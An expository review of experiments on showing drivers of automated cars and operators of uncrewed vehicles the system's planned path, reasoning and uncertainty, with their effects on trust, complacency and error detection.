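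Other answers in the follow-up suggest that the lines persuaded people. Everyone watched the same ride, but viewers who saw both sets of lines rated the car's acceleration and braking at 5.83 out of 7, while viewers who saw none rated them at 4.88. The viewers were crediting software for human driving. A person had driven the car, to leave more computing power for recording, and the software had worked out its plans afterwards.

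The 2022 experiment in Ulm found the reverse. Viewers who saw the car's planned path rated their trust at 3.11 out of 5, and those who didn't rated it at 3.54. Colley and colleagues had drawn the paths by hand in video-editing software, and the street was crowded, so the lines may have looked less convincing. Viewers who saw no marks may also have assumed that the car could see everything. Those who saw the path rated the car lower at predicting what pedestrians and other vehicles would do, perhaps because the path gave them something to find fault with. Similarly, one viewer in the 2023 follow-up said that the colours for uncertainty raised doubts about whether the car could drive at all.

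People trusted the car more when it displayed its path in Wang's simulator and in the 2023 footage. The path made no clear difference in the animation, and in the Ulm experiment it lowered trust. Later literature makes these findings look more consistent than they are. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites the Ulm experiment as evidence that showing the planned path increases trust, but the experiment's results section reports a decrease.

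In their own study, published in July 2026, they tested what happens when a display adapts to its user over several days. The 74 participants took simulated rides online as passengers. Some had no display, some had one designed by experts, and some designed their own. For the rest, a program picked a new design after each short ride on the first day, 10 or 15 times in all, based on the participant's ratings of trust, perceived safety, workload and appearance. Over the next two days, about half of the participants with a display kept their design, and the program adjusted the others' displays once a day.

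Among people whose display kept adapting, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.5 to 4.7 out of 5 over three days. Their mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20, mostly by the second day, perhaps only because they were getting used to the task. They trusted the car more than people with a fixed display did, but the gap did not widen reliably over the three days, so part of it may have been there from the start. The planned path was one of several features the program could switch on or off, fade or resize, and the ratings don't isolate its effect from the others.

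The simulated car drove the same way throughout, while the program repeatedly adjusted only the display to increase the trust people reported. That is reasonable for passengers who have nothing to do, but it could be dangerous for a supervisor, because the most reassuring display may not be the one that best exposes errors. Colley and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or takeovers, and they note that an optimised design could affect how people monitor the car.

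An adaptive display could also undermine the missing-box cue. A missing mark is informative only if the driver can see a mark on every detected object. The program in this study could fade the colouring on detected objects to a tenth of its full strength, or turn it off, if the participant preferred a cleaner view. A driver with that display would have trouble telling a pedestrian the car had missed from one it had detected but marked too faintly to notice.

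## Showing drivers the car's confidence and its limits

A confidence signal can be much simpler than a drawn path, since a row of bars or a single symbol on the dashboard is enough. But the driver can't check it against the road as she can check a path, so if six of seven bars are lit, she has to either accept the estimate or ignore it.

### Seven bars and an uncertain face

Two simulator experiments from 2013 shaped most of the later work. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 drivers supervise a car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars that showed how able the car was to drive itself, and the other did not. More bars filled as the car's confidence rose, and Krüger, Driessen and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, compare them to the signal strength display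 on a mobile phone. Drivers who saw the bars took control faster when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a single symbol, a confused face with open palms, that appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Drivers worked on other tasks while the car drove, and each driver tried a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. Only one group saw the face. When the automation failed, that group had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin. They also had better situation awareness, understood better where the car could fail, and trusted the car more.

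(Readers may come across the opposite result. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, describe Beller's times to collision as "significantly lower" with the symbol. They present this as a gain in safety, so it is probably a slip, and the same team gave the right direction a year later.)

### Why trust can rise or fall

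Colley and colleagues point out that displaying uncertainty raised drivers' trust in the car in Beller's experiment and lowered it in Helldin's. Both can be good outcomes, because trust is useful only where the car is reliable.

As an invented example, suppose a car handles 99% of situations in clear weather and 70% in heavy snow, and a driver without a display trusts it to handle 85% in both. If an accurate display brought her trust into line with the car's ability, a researcher who asked her after a snowy drive would find that the display had lowered her trust by 15 points, and one who asked after a clear drive would find a rise of 14. Her trust would have become more accurate in both cases. Helldin's drivers travelled through snow, which fits their lower trust ratings. Beller's experiment used a face that appeared only when the situation was unclear, and the absence of such a signal is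 reassuring.

Another possible explanation for Beller's result is that people warm to a face. Researchers can't test this with average trust. They need to measure whether each driver's trust rises and falls with the car's actual ability, a property called resolution. Alexander Kunze measured resolution in his doctoral research at Loughborough University in England.

### A heartbeat on the dashboard

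In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, with a number beside it. The heartbeat ran at 50 beats per minute when uncertainty was low and at up to 140 when it was high. The panel flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

The 34 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car that drove along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes, while they did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog came and went, cutting visibility from about a kilometre to 91 metres at its thickest, and the pulse changed with the fog. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right. A car at 70 mph covers 91 metres in about three seconds, so drivers could not see the stopped vehicle for the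 first few seconds after the request.

| | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each driver's shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time from the request to the first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The two groups reacted about equally fast, and the difference in response time could easily be chance. But drivers with the heartbeat kept more distance and swerved less sharply, as one would expect if they already knew what was around them. Other measurements support this explanation. When the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the traffic, drivers with the heartbeat gave more correct answers. They also spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road in the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request than in the clear 40 seconds before that. Drivers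 without the display did not shift their attention between the two periods.

Among drivers with the heartbeat, trust fell as the fog thickened and recovered as it lifted, as resolution requires. Among the other drivers, trust stayed much the same, which is odd because they could see the fog too. Perhaps they did not know that fog scatters the pulses of some of a car's sensors. If so, the heartbeat was useful because it showed drivers how the fog they could already see affected the car.

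The gain in time to collision is 1.1 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.2, so the benefit could be anything from trivial to very large. The test conditions also favoured the display. Fog was the only source of uncertainty, the pulse tracked it exactly, and the one failure came when the pulse was at its highest. Participants had practised for 30 to 40 minutes beforehand, with several emergency manoeuvres. The car also issued a takeover request, so nobody faced a failure without warning.

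However, people who had the heartbeat reported more effort, and they completed fewer search tasks even when the air was clear and the pulse was slow. They disliked having to check the panel constantly for changes. Shortly before the request, they were spending 12% of their time looking at it instead of the road. The researchers doubted that owners would keep up that effort with a car that usually drove well, and they cited earlier work in which people who watched such a display for a long time began to miss changes.

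Helldin's later thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, describes a similar trade-off across several kinds of machine. Showing operators more can improve performance and trust calibration, but it may also increase workload and decision time. Drivers may also disagree about whether they want the information. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites interviews in which drivers were sharply divided in their attitudes to uncertainty displays.

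### One signal or several

A single pulse doesn't show what the car is unsure about. If the car is steering well but its distance control is unreliable, a driver who sees only a general warning may stop trusting both. Kunze's team therefore tried separate signals for different functions.

In a simulator, the effect of these signals on takeovers depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, drivers said the extra workload was a major obstacle. Kunze concludes in his thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), that designers who add this kind of detail have to watch workload in particular.

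Putting the signals on the road itself, where the driver is already looking, might reduce the work. In the 2018 paper, 46 people sorted pictures of such overlays, some for steering and some for speed and distance, from least to most urgent. The overlays varied in 11 ways, including size, brightness, movement and colour. Changes of hue worked best, since people ordered them consistently and liked them.

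The researchers asked about urgency instead of uncertainty because people in pilot tests struggled with the ideas of a system's uncertainty and reliability. This made the result easier to interpret but less relevant. Someone who ranks red above yellow understands that red is more urgent, but may still think it marks a danger on the road instead of its intended meaning, that the car might be wrong.

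### Signals that don't need a glance

The main complaint about the heartbeat was that people had to look at it, so Kunze's team turned to signals that drivers can notice without looking directly at them. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) studied which properties of a light could convey uncertainty at the edge of vision (*Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays*). The team also tested seat vibrations. People found these more intuitive for rising uncertainty than for falling uncertainty, and gave the highest ratings to changes in strength and rhythm.

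The final design combined a light strip with the vibrating seat, which vibrated only at the highest level of uncertainty. In a simulator, people with this display made fewer monitoring glances and reported less workload than people with the heartbeat display. Krüger and colleagues also report that it improved takeovers. In the abstract of his thesis, Kunze claims only that the new display kept the benefits of the heartbeat display with less effort. Either result would favour the strip and the seat, because they work at least as well and leave the driver's eyes free.

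Krüger's own experiment used touch to show what the uncertainty was about. Fourteen people in a simulator wore a belt with 16 small motors. When another vehicle was on course to reach theirs within nine seconds, the belt vibrated on the side it was coming from, more strongly as it got closer. If the sensors could not determine which of two lanes the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth between the two positions. People understood the signal and used it when they needed it, mainly in fog. The sample was small, and the belt assisted human drivers rather than reporting on an automated one. But the design avoids a weakness of the pulse and the face, because the wearer feels both that something is approaching and how uncertain its position is.

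### A warning next to a film

Many Level 3 drivers will want to watch videos during the drive. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) showed 215 people short documentaries on a simulated head-up display during a drive of about 14 minutes in an Australian simulator. One group saw only the films. A second group also saw bars beside the picture that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, while the sound continued. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

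The uncertainty ratings came from eighteen specialists, not from software. They had watched the drive beforehand and turned a mouse wheel to rate how stable or complex each moment was, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

| | Time looking at the film area, whole drive | The same, leaving out moments of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Films only | 473 s | 430 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s |
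| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s | 332 s |

The bars alone did not make people watch the road more. People with only the bars watched the films more, though that difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers compared recordings of where the groups looked and noticed that people with only the bars were slow to look at a pedestrian who seemed about to step into the road.

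People in the two interrupted groups unsurprisingly looked at the film less overall, since it kept disappearing. They also looked at it less during the times when it was playing for everyone (right-hand column), and kept glancing up at the road between interruptions. The interruptions had no significant effect on what people remembered of the films or on how usable they found the car.

The experiment measured where people looked. Participants also had to press a button whenever they saw a certain roadside sign, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they caught or how fast they responded. This is weak evidence against the interruptions, because the researchers had added the signs mainly to give people a reason to look up. The results also leave open whether the extra looking would have led to better takeovers.

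Gerber's bars and Kunze's heartbeat were both visual displays next to another task, but they led to different results. The heartbeat flashed when it changed, it had a simple cause that people could see outside, and long practice with emergencies had given them a reason to care. The bars rose and fell with the traffic throughout the drive, and a person absorbed in a film had to decide each time whether to look up, a decision the interruptions made unnecessary.

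A car can also use its uncertainty to give drivers early notice of a takeover request. Tekkesinoglu and Lars Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested such an alert online with 60 people. With the alert, participants rated the amount of notice, their own preparedness and the effectiveness of the warnings higher. They also better understood the reason for the takeover request. Switching from another task became only modestly easier, and it remained hard for people who were very distracted. These results are mostly people's own ratings, so they show that drivers would welcome the alert. The simulator study by the other Kunze is better evidence that early notice leads to safer driving.

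### When drivers wait for the alarm

The experiments so far mostly tested how people respond after a problem arises. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez, 2021) tested whether drivers would act, or prepare to act, before a problem arose.

Forty-eight drivers, half of them novices, supervised a Level 2 car in a simulator at the University of Toronto. The car stayed in its lane and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it could brake at no more than 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, so it could not always stop for a vehicle that braked hard. Each driver met eight traffic conflicts over four short drives. The car could handle four of the conflicts by itself, and in the other four the driver had to act to avoid a collision.

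Attentive drivers could see every conflict coming. In one, a slow tractor held up a line of vehicles on a country road, and their brake lights came on one after another until the vehicle directly in front of the driver braked. Drivers had about half a minute of warning in this case and roughly ten seconds in the others. A word-matching task on a touchscreen, with a small cash bonus, competed for their attention.

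Sixteen drivers had a baseline display that showed only whether the automation was on. Another 16 had a display that showed the car's capability as up to four green bars across the road ahead. Four bars meant the car could cope even if the vehicle in front stopped dead, and fewer bars meant it could cope only with gentler braking. The bars turned orange when the vehicle in front braked and the car could handle it. If the car couldn't handle the braking, the bars turned red, a brake symbol appeared and three beeps sounded. This takeover request came only once the conflict had begun.

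The last 16 drivers had the capability display and the takeover requests, plus a small map in a corner of the windscreen. The map showed the other vehicles involved in a developing conflict and where they might go.

The researchers counted a driver as anticipating a conflict if she intervened before it began or visibly prepared to, for example by moving a foot towards the brake. Three raters judged this from video. A driver who had not looked at any of the warning signs in the traffic did not count as anticipating the conflict, because the movement might have been a coincidence.

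| Compared with the baseline display | Capability display | Capability display and traffic map |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating a conflict | Divided by 3.79 | Multiplied by 2.58 |
| Interventions before the conflict began | None at all | No clear difference |
| First look at the warning signs | Later | No clear difference |
| Share of time looking at the warning signs | Lower | No clear difference |
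| Share of time looking at the touchscreen once the signs were visible | Higher | Lower |
| Smallest gap to the other vehicle, where the driver had to act | Longer | Longer |
| Smallest gap, where the car could cope | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +1.59 | +0.94 |

If drivers with the baseline display anticipated 30% of conflicts, these odds ratios would mean that drivers with the capability display anticipated about 10%, and drivers who also had the map about 53%. The first ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 1.41 to 10.22, so the size of the harm is very uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

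Drivers with the capability display were complacent supervisors. They looked at the traffic later and less, and none intervened early. Some prepared to act but then waited for the beeps, as if they had seen the problem but were relying on the car's warning to know when it was serious.

In this experiment, though, waiting for the alarm worked. When the driver had to act, people with the capability display kept longer gaps than people with the baseline, who got no alarm. The shorter gaps elsewhere may also be harmless, since the car could handle those conflicts and orange bars showed drivers that it could. The takeover requests never failed, so drivers who relied on them were never left without a warning. In a silent failure, the same drivers would have been looking at the touchscreen more and the traffic less, with no beeps to alert them. The experiment did not include a silent failure, so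 the harm from their complacency remains a prediction.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the display caused the complacency, because the bars always came with the takeover request, and a reliable alarm alone might make people stop watching. But the bars could also have contributed. They depended on the gap to the vehicle directly in front, so when trouble built up further along the road, they stayed green until that vehicle braked. A driver who took green bars to mean that all was well would have had less reason to look for the tractor. Kunze's heartbeat display, by contrast, sped up before the failure and prompted people to look outside.

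Drivers rated the car as more useful and more satisfying with the capability display than with the baseline, and more satisfying than with the map. A manufacturer who chose a display by customer ratings would therefore have picked the one that did most to stop drivers from anticipating. Measuring workload would not have revealed this problem either, since it averaged 40 out of 100 with the baseline, 31 with the capability display and 35 with the map, and these differences could be due to chance.

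Adding the map seems to have undone the harm, but there are two reasons for caution. First, drivers with the map did not intervene early significantly more often than drivers with the baseline, so most of the gain came from preparation. That gain still matters, because drivers with the map had the longest gaps where action was necessary. Second, the map used perfect information from the simulator and showed only vehicles relevant to a conflict. On a real road, a car would need data from other vehicles and roadside equipment to have the same information, and it would have to determine which vehicles mattered. A relevant vehicle missing from the map would be another kind of silent failure.

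How much drivers benefited also depended on their experience. With the map, experienced drivers kept longer gaps than novices, even though they took more long glances at the touchscreen. He and colleagues suggest that the experienced drivers understood the map faster. In Kunze's test of separate signals for separate functions, less experienced drivers benefited most, so there is no simple rule about who needs such displays.

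Each of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, and complacency may take longer to develop. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had people watch videos of rides with uncertainty displays in the morning and evening on three days. Trust and perceived safety rose over that time. The viewers had nothing to supervise, so the study could not test whether they would also have monitored the car less.

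### How much complacency a driver can afford

A confidence signal can do more harm than good if drivers miss too many of the errors it doesn't flag. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car makes 20 dangerous errors. It suspects and flags 12 of them, and the other 8 are silent failures. Without the signal, drivers would catch 70% of the 20 errors, or 14. With it, they catch 95% of the 12 flagged errors, or 11.4 on average, so they must also catch at least 2.6 of the 8 silent failures (32.5%) to do as well as before.

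| Share of the 8 silent failures that drivers still catch | Silent failures caught | All errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (no complacency) | 5.6 | 17.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| 32.5% (break-even) | 2.6 | 14.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 13.0 |

By the table's figures, the signal would still help slightly if drivers became half as good at catching silent failures. But the table assumes that silent failures are as easy to catch as the others, and they may well be harder. A car is likely to report low confidence in fog or snow, when a driver also expects trouble, and it may report high confidence when it misidentifies an odd object on a clear day.

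Suppose that without a signal, drivers catch 90% of the 12 errors the car suspects and 40% of the 8 it doesn't. The total is still 14, but the signal now adds very little, raising the number of suspected errors caught from 10.8 to 11.4. If drivers then catch less than 32.5% of the errors the car doesn't suspect, down from 40%, the signal does net harm. An experimenter would have trouble detecting a drop that small.

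So far every signal has preceded a real error. If the car also gave 60 false signals, when it was unsure but would not have made an error, drivers would see 72 signals, and 12 of them, or one in six, would precede an error. If the false alarms made drivers respond less (the cry-wolf effect), so that they caught 80% of the signalled errors instead of 95%, they would have to catch 55% of the errors that came without a signal to break even.

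An engineer could make the car signal only when it is less sure. Suppose this halves the false signals to 30 but also loses 4 of the 12 real ones. The remaining 8 real signals are among 38, or about one in five, an improvement drivers would hardly notice. There are now 12 silent failures, and even if drivers catch 95% of the signalled errors, they have to catch 53% of the silent ones to do as well as before. Making the car signal more readily would reduce the silent failures. If it signalled 15 of the 20 errors and drivers caught 95% of those, they would do better than before even if they missed every silent failure. But there would also be many more false signals, and drivers would probably then catch fewer than 95% of the signalled errors.

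Better calibration, which engineers have pursued particularly with robots, would not remove this trade-off. A signal labelled "17% chance of failure" is perfectly calibrated if about one in six of its alerts precedes a failure, but the other five are still false alarms. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the driver has to do in response. Few people would put up with taking the wheel six times for one real emergency, but a glance at the road takes only a second or so. In Gerber's simulator, people put up with repeated interruptions to their films and kept looking up between them. Drivers can therefore tolerate many more false alarms from a confidence signal that requires a glance than from one that requires a takeover.

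## Showing the plan to operators of several uncrewed vehicles

Software for a group of uncrewed vehicles can propose a plan and wait for the operator's answer before any vehicle moves, so the operator often has longer to respond than a driver, who has a few seconds to react to a wrong path on the windscreen.

In a typical military version of the job, one operator sits at a screen and directs several aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. When orders arrive to search an area or defend a base, working out which vehicles should go where takes time, so a software agent (a program that takes in information and chooses actions to reach a goal) proposes a multi-step plan. Some of its plans are wrong, often because the operator has information the agent lacks, such as the contents of a message from the commander. She has to accept the good plans and reject the bad ones. Most of the research examines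 what the agent should show her besides the plan.

### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments build on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what an agent can display into three levels that match the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting). The examples below are invented.

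| Level | What the agent displays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and planned actions | Drone 2 will search the northern sector |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | Drone 2 is the fastest and has enough fuel |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success, and uncertainty | It should arrive in six minutes, but fog may slow it down |

In these terms, a planned trajectory or a multi-step plan belongs to level 1 and a confidence signal to level 3. Level 2 covers the reasons for a plan, which most of the car displays left out. Level 3 includes both predictions and uncertainty, although they may affect an operator in opposite ways. For example, a plan may seem more reliable when shown with a predicted arrival time and less reliable when shown with a note about fog.

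The levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the planned action and its predicted outcome. They expected workload to rise as operators had more to read, but an agent that calculates the chances of success saves the operator some work.

They did not expect more transparency to produce more trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. A better test is the share of good plans she accepts (the correct acceptance rate) and the share of bad plans she rejects (the correct rejection rate). Researchers need both rates, because an operator who rejects every plan has a correct rejection rate of 100% but accepts none of the good plans.

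### When three plans in eight are wrong

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. On each mission, the agent offered a top recommendation and a second choice. Outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the top recommendation wrong on three of every eight missions.

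*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the displays and gives the main results. The simplest display showed only the basic plans. Another added the agent's reasoning as text and as a diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked uncertainty by making a wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

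| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All decisions that were right | 68% | 80% | 86% |

(The plan-only rates come from subtracting the gains that Bhaskara reports, and the bottom row weights the two rates by five good recommendations and three bad ones.)

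An operator who accepted every top recommendation without reading it would have been right 62.5% of the time. People who saw only the plan did little better. Also showing the reasoning raised the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection by about the same amount. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points, but correct acceptances rose by only two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

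Showing the agent's reasoning probably helps operators catch mistakes, much as a drawn path can expose a missed pedestrian. Suppose the commander wants a quiet approach and the agent sends its fastest, noisiest boat. An operator who sees only the choice of boat has to work out what is wrong with it. If the display shows that the agent chose the boat for its speed, she can compare that reason with her orders and see the conflict at once, even if the agent hasn't flagged a problem.

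The benefit of the uncertainty display is harder to explain. If the agent was wrong because it lacked certain facts, showing its uncertainty should not have revealed the error. People also accepted just as many good plans as before, so the display did not just make them more suspicious. Perhaps they read a sentence about fog, went back to the intelligence reports and found the real problem there. Or the uncertain factors in the experiment may have tended to be the ones that made a plan wrong, which would be less encouraging because a real agent would not always be uncertain about the right things.

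Mercado and colleagues concluded that the fuller displays improved performance without increasing response time or workload. Trust and perceived usability also rose. These results look better than those for most of the car displays, but the people in this experiment had a specific question to answer and two plans to compare.

The operators also had good reason to check, since the agent was so often wrong. If it were right 95% of the time and operators kept the rates they had with the fullest display, they would accept 89% of the good plans and reject 81% of the bad ones, so about 89% of their decisions would be right. Accepting every plan would be right 95% of the time. Operators would presumably accept plans from a better agent more readily, but then they would also miss a larger share of its errors. Whether that is better overall depends on how serious each mistake is, since rejecting a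 good plan may waste some fuel, while accepting a bad one may lose a vehicle.

### Separating predictions from doubts

Mercado's fullest display added uncertainty to the reasoning but had no separate layer of predicted outcomes. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues studied a similar agent, which helped people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles, in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). A 2016 report by Stowers's team describes three displays that separated predicted outcomes from uncertainty. All three showed the agent's reasoning. The second also showed the predicted success of each plan in terms of time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and the third added uncertainty to that.

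The statement of uncertainty described what the agent was uncertain about and what it had assumed instead. In one case, the search time was unknown, and the agent assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly. An assumption like this is more useful to an operator than a percentage because it can give her a specific reason to reject the plan, for example if she knows that the man is hiding in dense woodland.

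Bhaskara reports that people accepted good plans least often when shown reasoning alone, and most often with the fullest display, which added predictions and uncertainty. They found the display with reasoning and predictions the most usable, and the fullest display the least usable. The 2016 report did not include the statistics, so these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, people accepted the most good plans with the display they found least usable. Drivers in the Toronto simulator similarly preferred the display that most hindered them from anticipating conflicts.

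Australian researchers, including Shayne Loft, have since run a series of experiments on the same kind of task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* examines whether operators should be able to choose how much the agent shows. In its experiment, 73 students at the University of Western Australia each completed 150 missions, whereas Mercado's participants made only 24 decisions each. In each mission, the students had to choose the better of two vehicles to send to a search area.

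The researchers used their earlier experiments to decide how many participants they needed. In those experiments, high transparency improved accuracy over low transparency by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If individual gains follow a bell curve, about two people in three do better with the fuller display and one in three does worse.

The drawbacks of transparency also look small. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, describes earlier experiments in which transparency made people more accurate without slowing their decisions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also cites gains in correct acceptances and correct rejections. However, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*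 notes that some studies found no benefit, and that in others people became less accurate because the extra information inclined them to agree with the agent.

A convincing explanation for a bad plan can do harm, so it matters whether the agent recommends a plan at all or just provides information and leaves the choice to the operator. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately. They expected the information to help most when people had no recommendation.

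They found the opposite. The information improved people's decisions only when they also had a recommendation, even though they examined it more closely without one. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate on average. A recommendation may let people check the information against one proposed choice instead of weighing every factor for both vehicles. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the way a drawn path lets people check a specific line instead of judging the road in general.

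*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that information about the agent's confidence did not improve accuracy. This seems to conflict with Mercado's result, in which showing uncertainty produced the largest gain in correct rejections. The content of the message may explain the difference. An operator who reads that fog may affect speed can look up the weather, but a general level of confidence, like a row of bars on a dashboard, doesn't tell her what to check.

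### A convoy and the age of a report

More explanation can also make people less careful. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two simulator experiments, each with 60 mostly young participants. The operator rode in one vehicle of a convoy and supervised two others, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. An agent called RoboLeader monitored the route ahead and suggested detours around possible dangers, such as dense fog or a roadside bomb.

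RoboLeader made six suggestions in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong. To catch a wrong one, operators had to use messages from their commander, who might report that a danger marked on the map had cleared. These messages arrived mixed with others for different units. Operators also had to search the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command.

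Each operator saw one of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended a route change. The second added the reason, for example "Activity in area: Dense Fog". The longest also gave the age of the information, such as one, four or six hours.

In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the current route. In the second, it also showed dangers on the proposed detour, and the two longer message types listed all of these dangers and described how RoboLeader had weighed them.

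| | Good detours accepted | Bad detours accepted | Right decisions, out of 18 | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| No reason | 93% | 54% | 14.1 | 7.6 s |
| Reason | 91% | 19% | 15.7 | 7.5 s |
| Reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 14.7 | 8.1 s |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| No reason | 69% | 17% | 13.2 | 10.9 s |
| Reasons | 68% | 15% | 13.3 | 12.5 s |
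| Reasons and age of report | 74% | 25% | 13.4 | 12.5 s |

In the first experiment, operators given no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six bad detours. Those given a reason accepted 1.14, but adding the age of the report raised the average to 2.65. The 95% confidence interval for this increase of 1.5 is roughly 0.3 to 2.7, so adding the age probably did harm, but how much is very uncertain.

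Operators differed widely, which the averages don't show. Eight accepted all six bad detours, and six of those eight were not shown a reason. Seventeen accepted none, including nine of the 20 who saw only the reason. Stating a reason may work partly by keeping some operators from giving up checking entirely.

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a bad detour as a sign of complacency, which is somewhat unfair to the operators. In the first experiment, they were told that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, so someone who took every detour wasted time but, as far as she knew, took no added risk. This doesn't explain why the three groups differed, but it makes the 54% figure less alarming.

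### Why a few extra words might do harm

Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overload people, but their results don't support this well. The longest message in the first experiment had only a few more words than the middle one, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. On separate scales from 0 to 100, operators who saw the age of the report rated time pressure at 46 and frustration at 34, while those who saw only the reason rated them at 62 and 49. If the extra information had overloaded operators, they would be expected to feel more hurried.

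The researchers favor the explanation that operators found the information ambiguous. Operators saw the age of a report rather than a level of confidence, and had to decide for themselves what it meant. After four hours, a report of fog may be worthless but a report of a bomb may still be accurate. People who were unsure how to use the number may have left the decision to RoboLeader. This would fit the lower time pressure, since deferring to an agent is less hectic than checking its work. But the experiment did not measure whether people found the information ambiguous. They may instead have thought that a recommendation with a precise time came from a better source.

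A designer would not have discovered the problem from trust ratings. Operators who saw only the reason accepted the fewest bad recommendations, yet they gave the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. Their average trust was 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 for operators without a reason and 62 for those who also saw the report's age. They may have trusted RoboLeader less because they had noticed more of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues said that transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent in this way.

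In the second experiment, the map marked dangers on the detour as well. Among operators given no reason, those in the second experiment accepted far fewer bad detours than those in the first (17% instead of 54%), but also fewer good ones (69% instead of 93%). Their total score was slightly lower, and they took about three seconds longer to decide. The fuller map seems to have made people more reluctant to take any detour, without making them much better at telling good ones from bad. These comparisons are less secure than comparisons within one experiment because the participants were different.

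RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference in the second experiment. Operators could already see the dangers on both routes, so they may have learned little from the messages. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same two experiments, concludes that showing the age of the report again appeared to encourage complacency, but the evidence is weak. The rise in bad acceptances, from 0.90 to 1.50 out of six, could easily be chance, and the total score was no lower. Operators who saw the age spent less time on the decisions they got wrong than operators who saw only the reasons (12.7 seconds versus 15.2), but that difference narrowly missed significance.

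Longer messages did seem to take longer to read in the second experiment. Operators needed about 1.7 seconds more when the messages included RoboLeader's reasons, though this difference was also not statistically significant. In a 2015 experiment by Wright's team, people guided a group of soldiers and a robot, choosing between routes. According to Bhaskara, they spent longer at each checkpoint when they could see the reasoning behind the options. Adding predictions of how each choice would affect the mission's resources did not slow them further, but they used more fuel than people who saw only the reasoning. An extra second or two could matter far more to a driver than to someone choosing a route for a stationary convoy.

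### Approving a plan and watching it run

The experiments by Mercado, Stowers, Wright and the Australian researchers all tested how operators chose a plan or vehicle, usually with a recommendation to accept or reject. Operators knew when they had to decide. RoboLeader announced each suggestion, operators had 15 seconds to acknowledge it, and the simulation then paused until they decided, so they never had to discover an error while the convoy was driving towards it.

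Monitoring a plan already under way differs from approving one, because a running plan continues while the operator looks elsewhere instead of waiting for her. Some systems wait only for a set time, then start the plan unless the operator has vetoed it. If she misses the deadline, she has in effect approved the plan without reading it.

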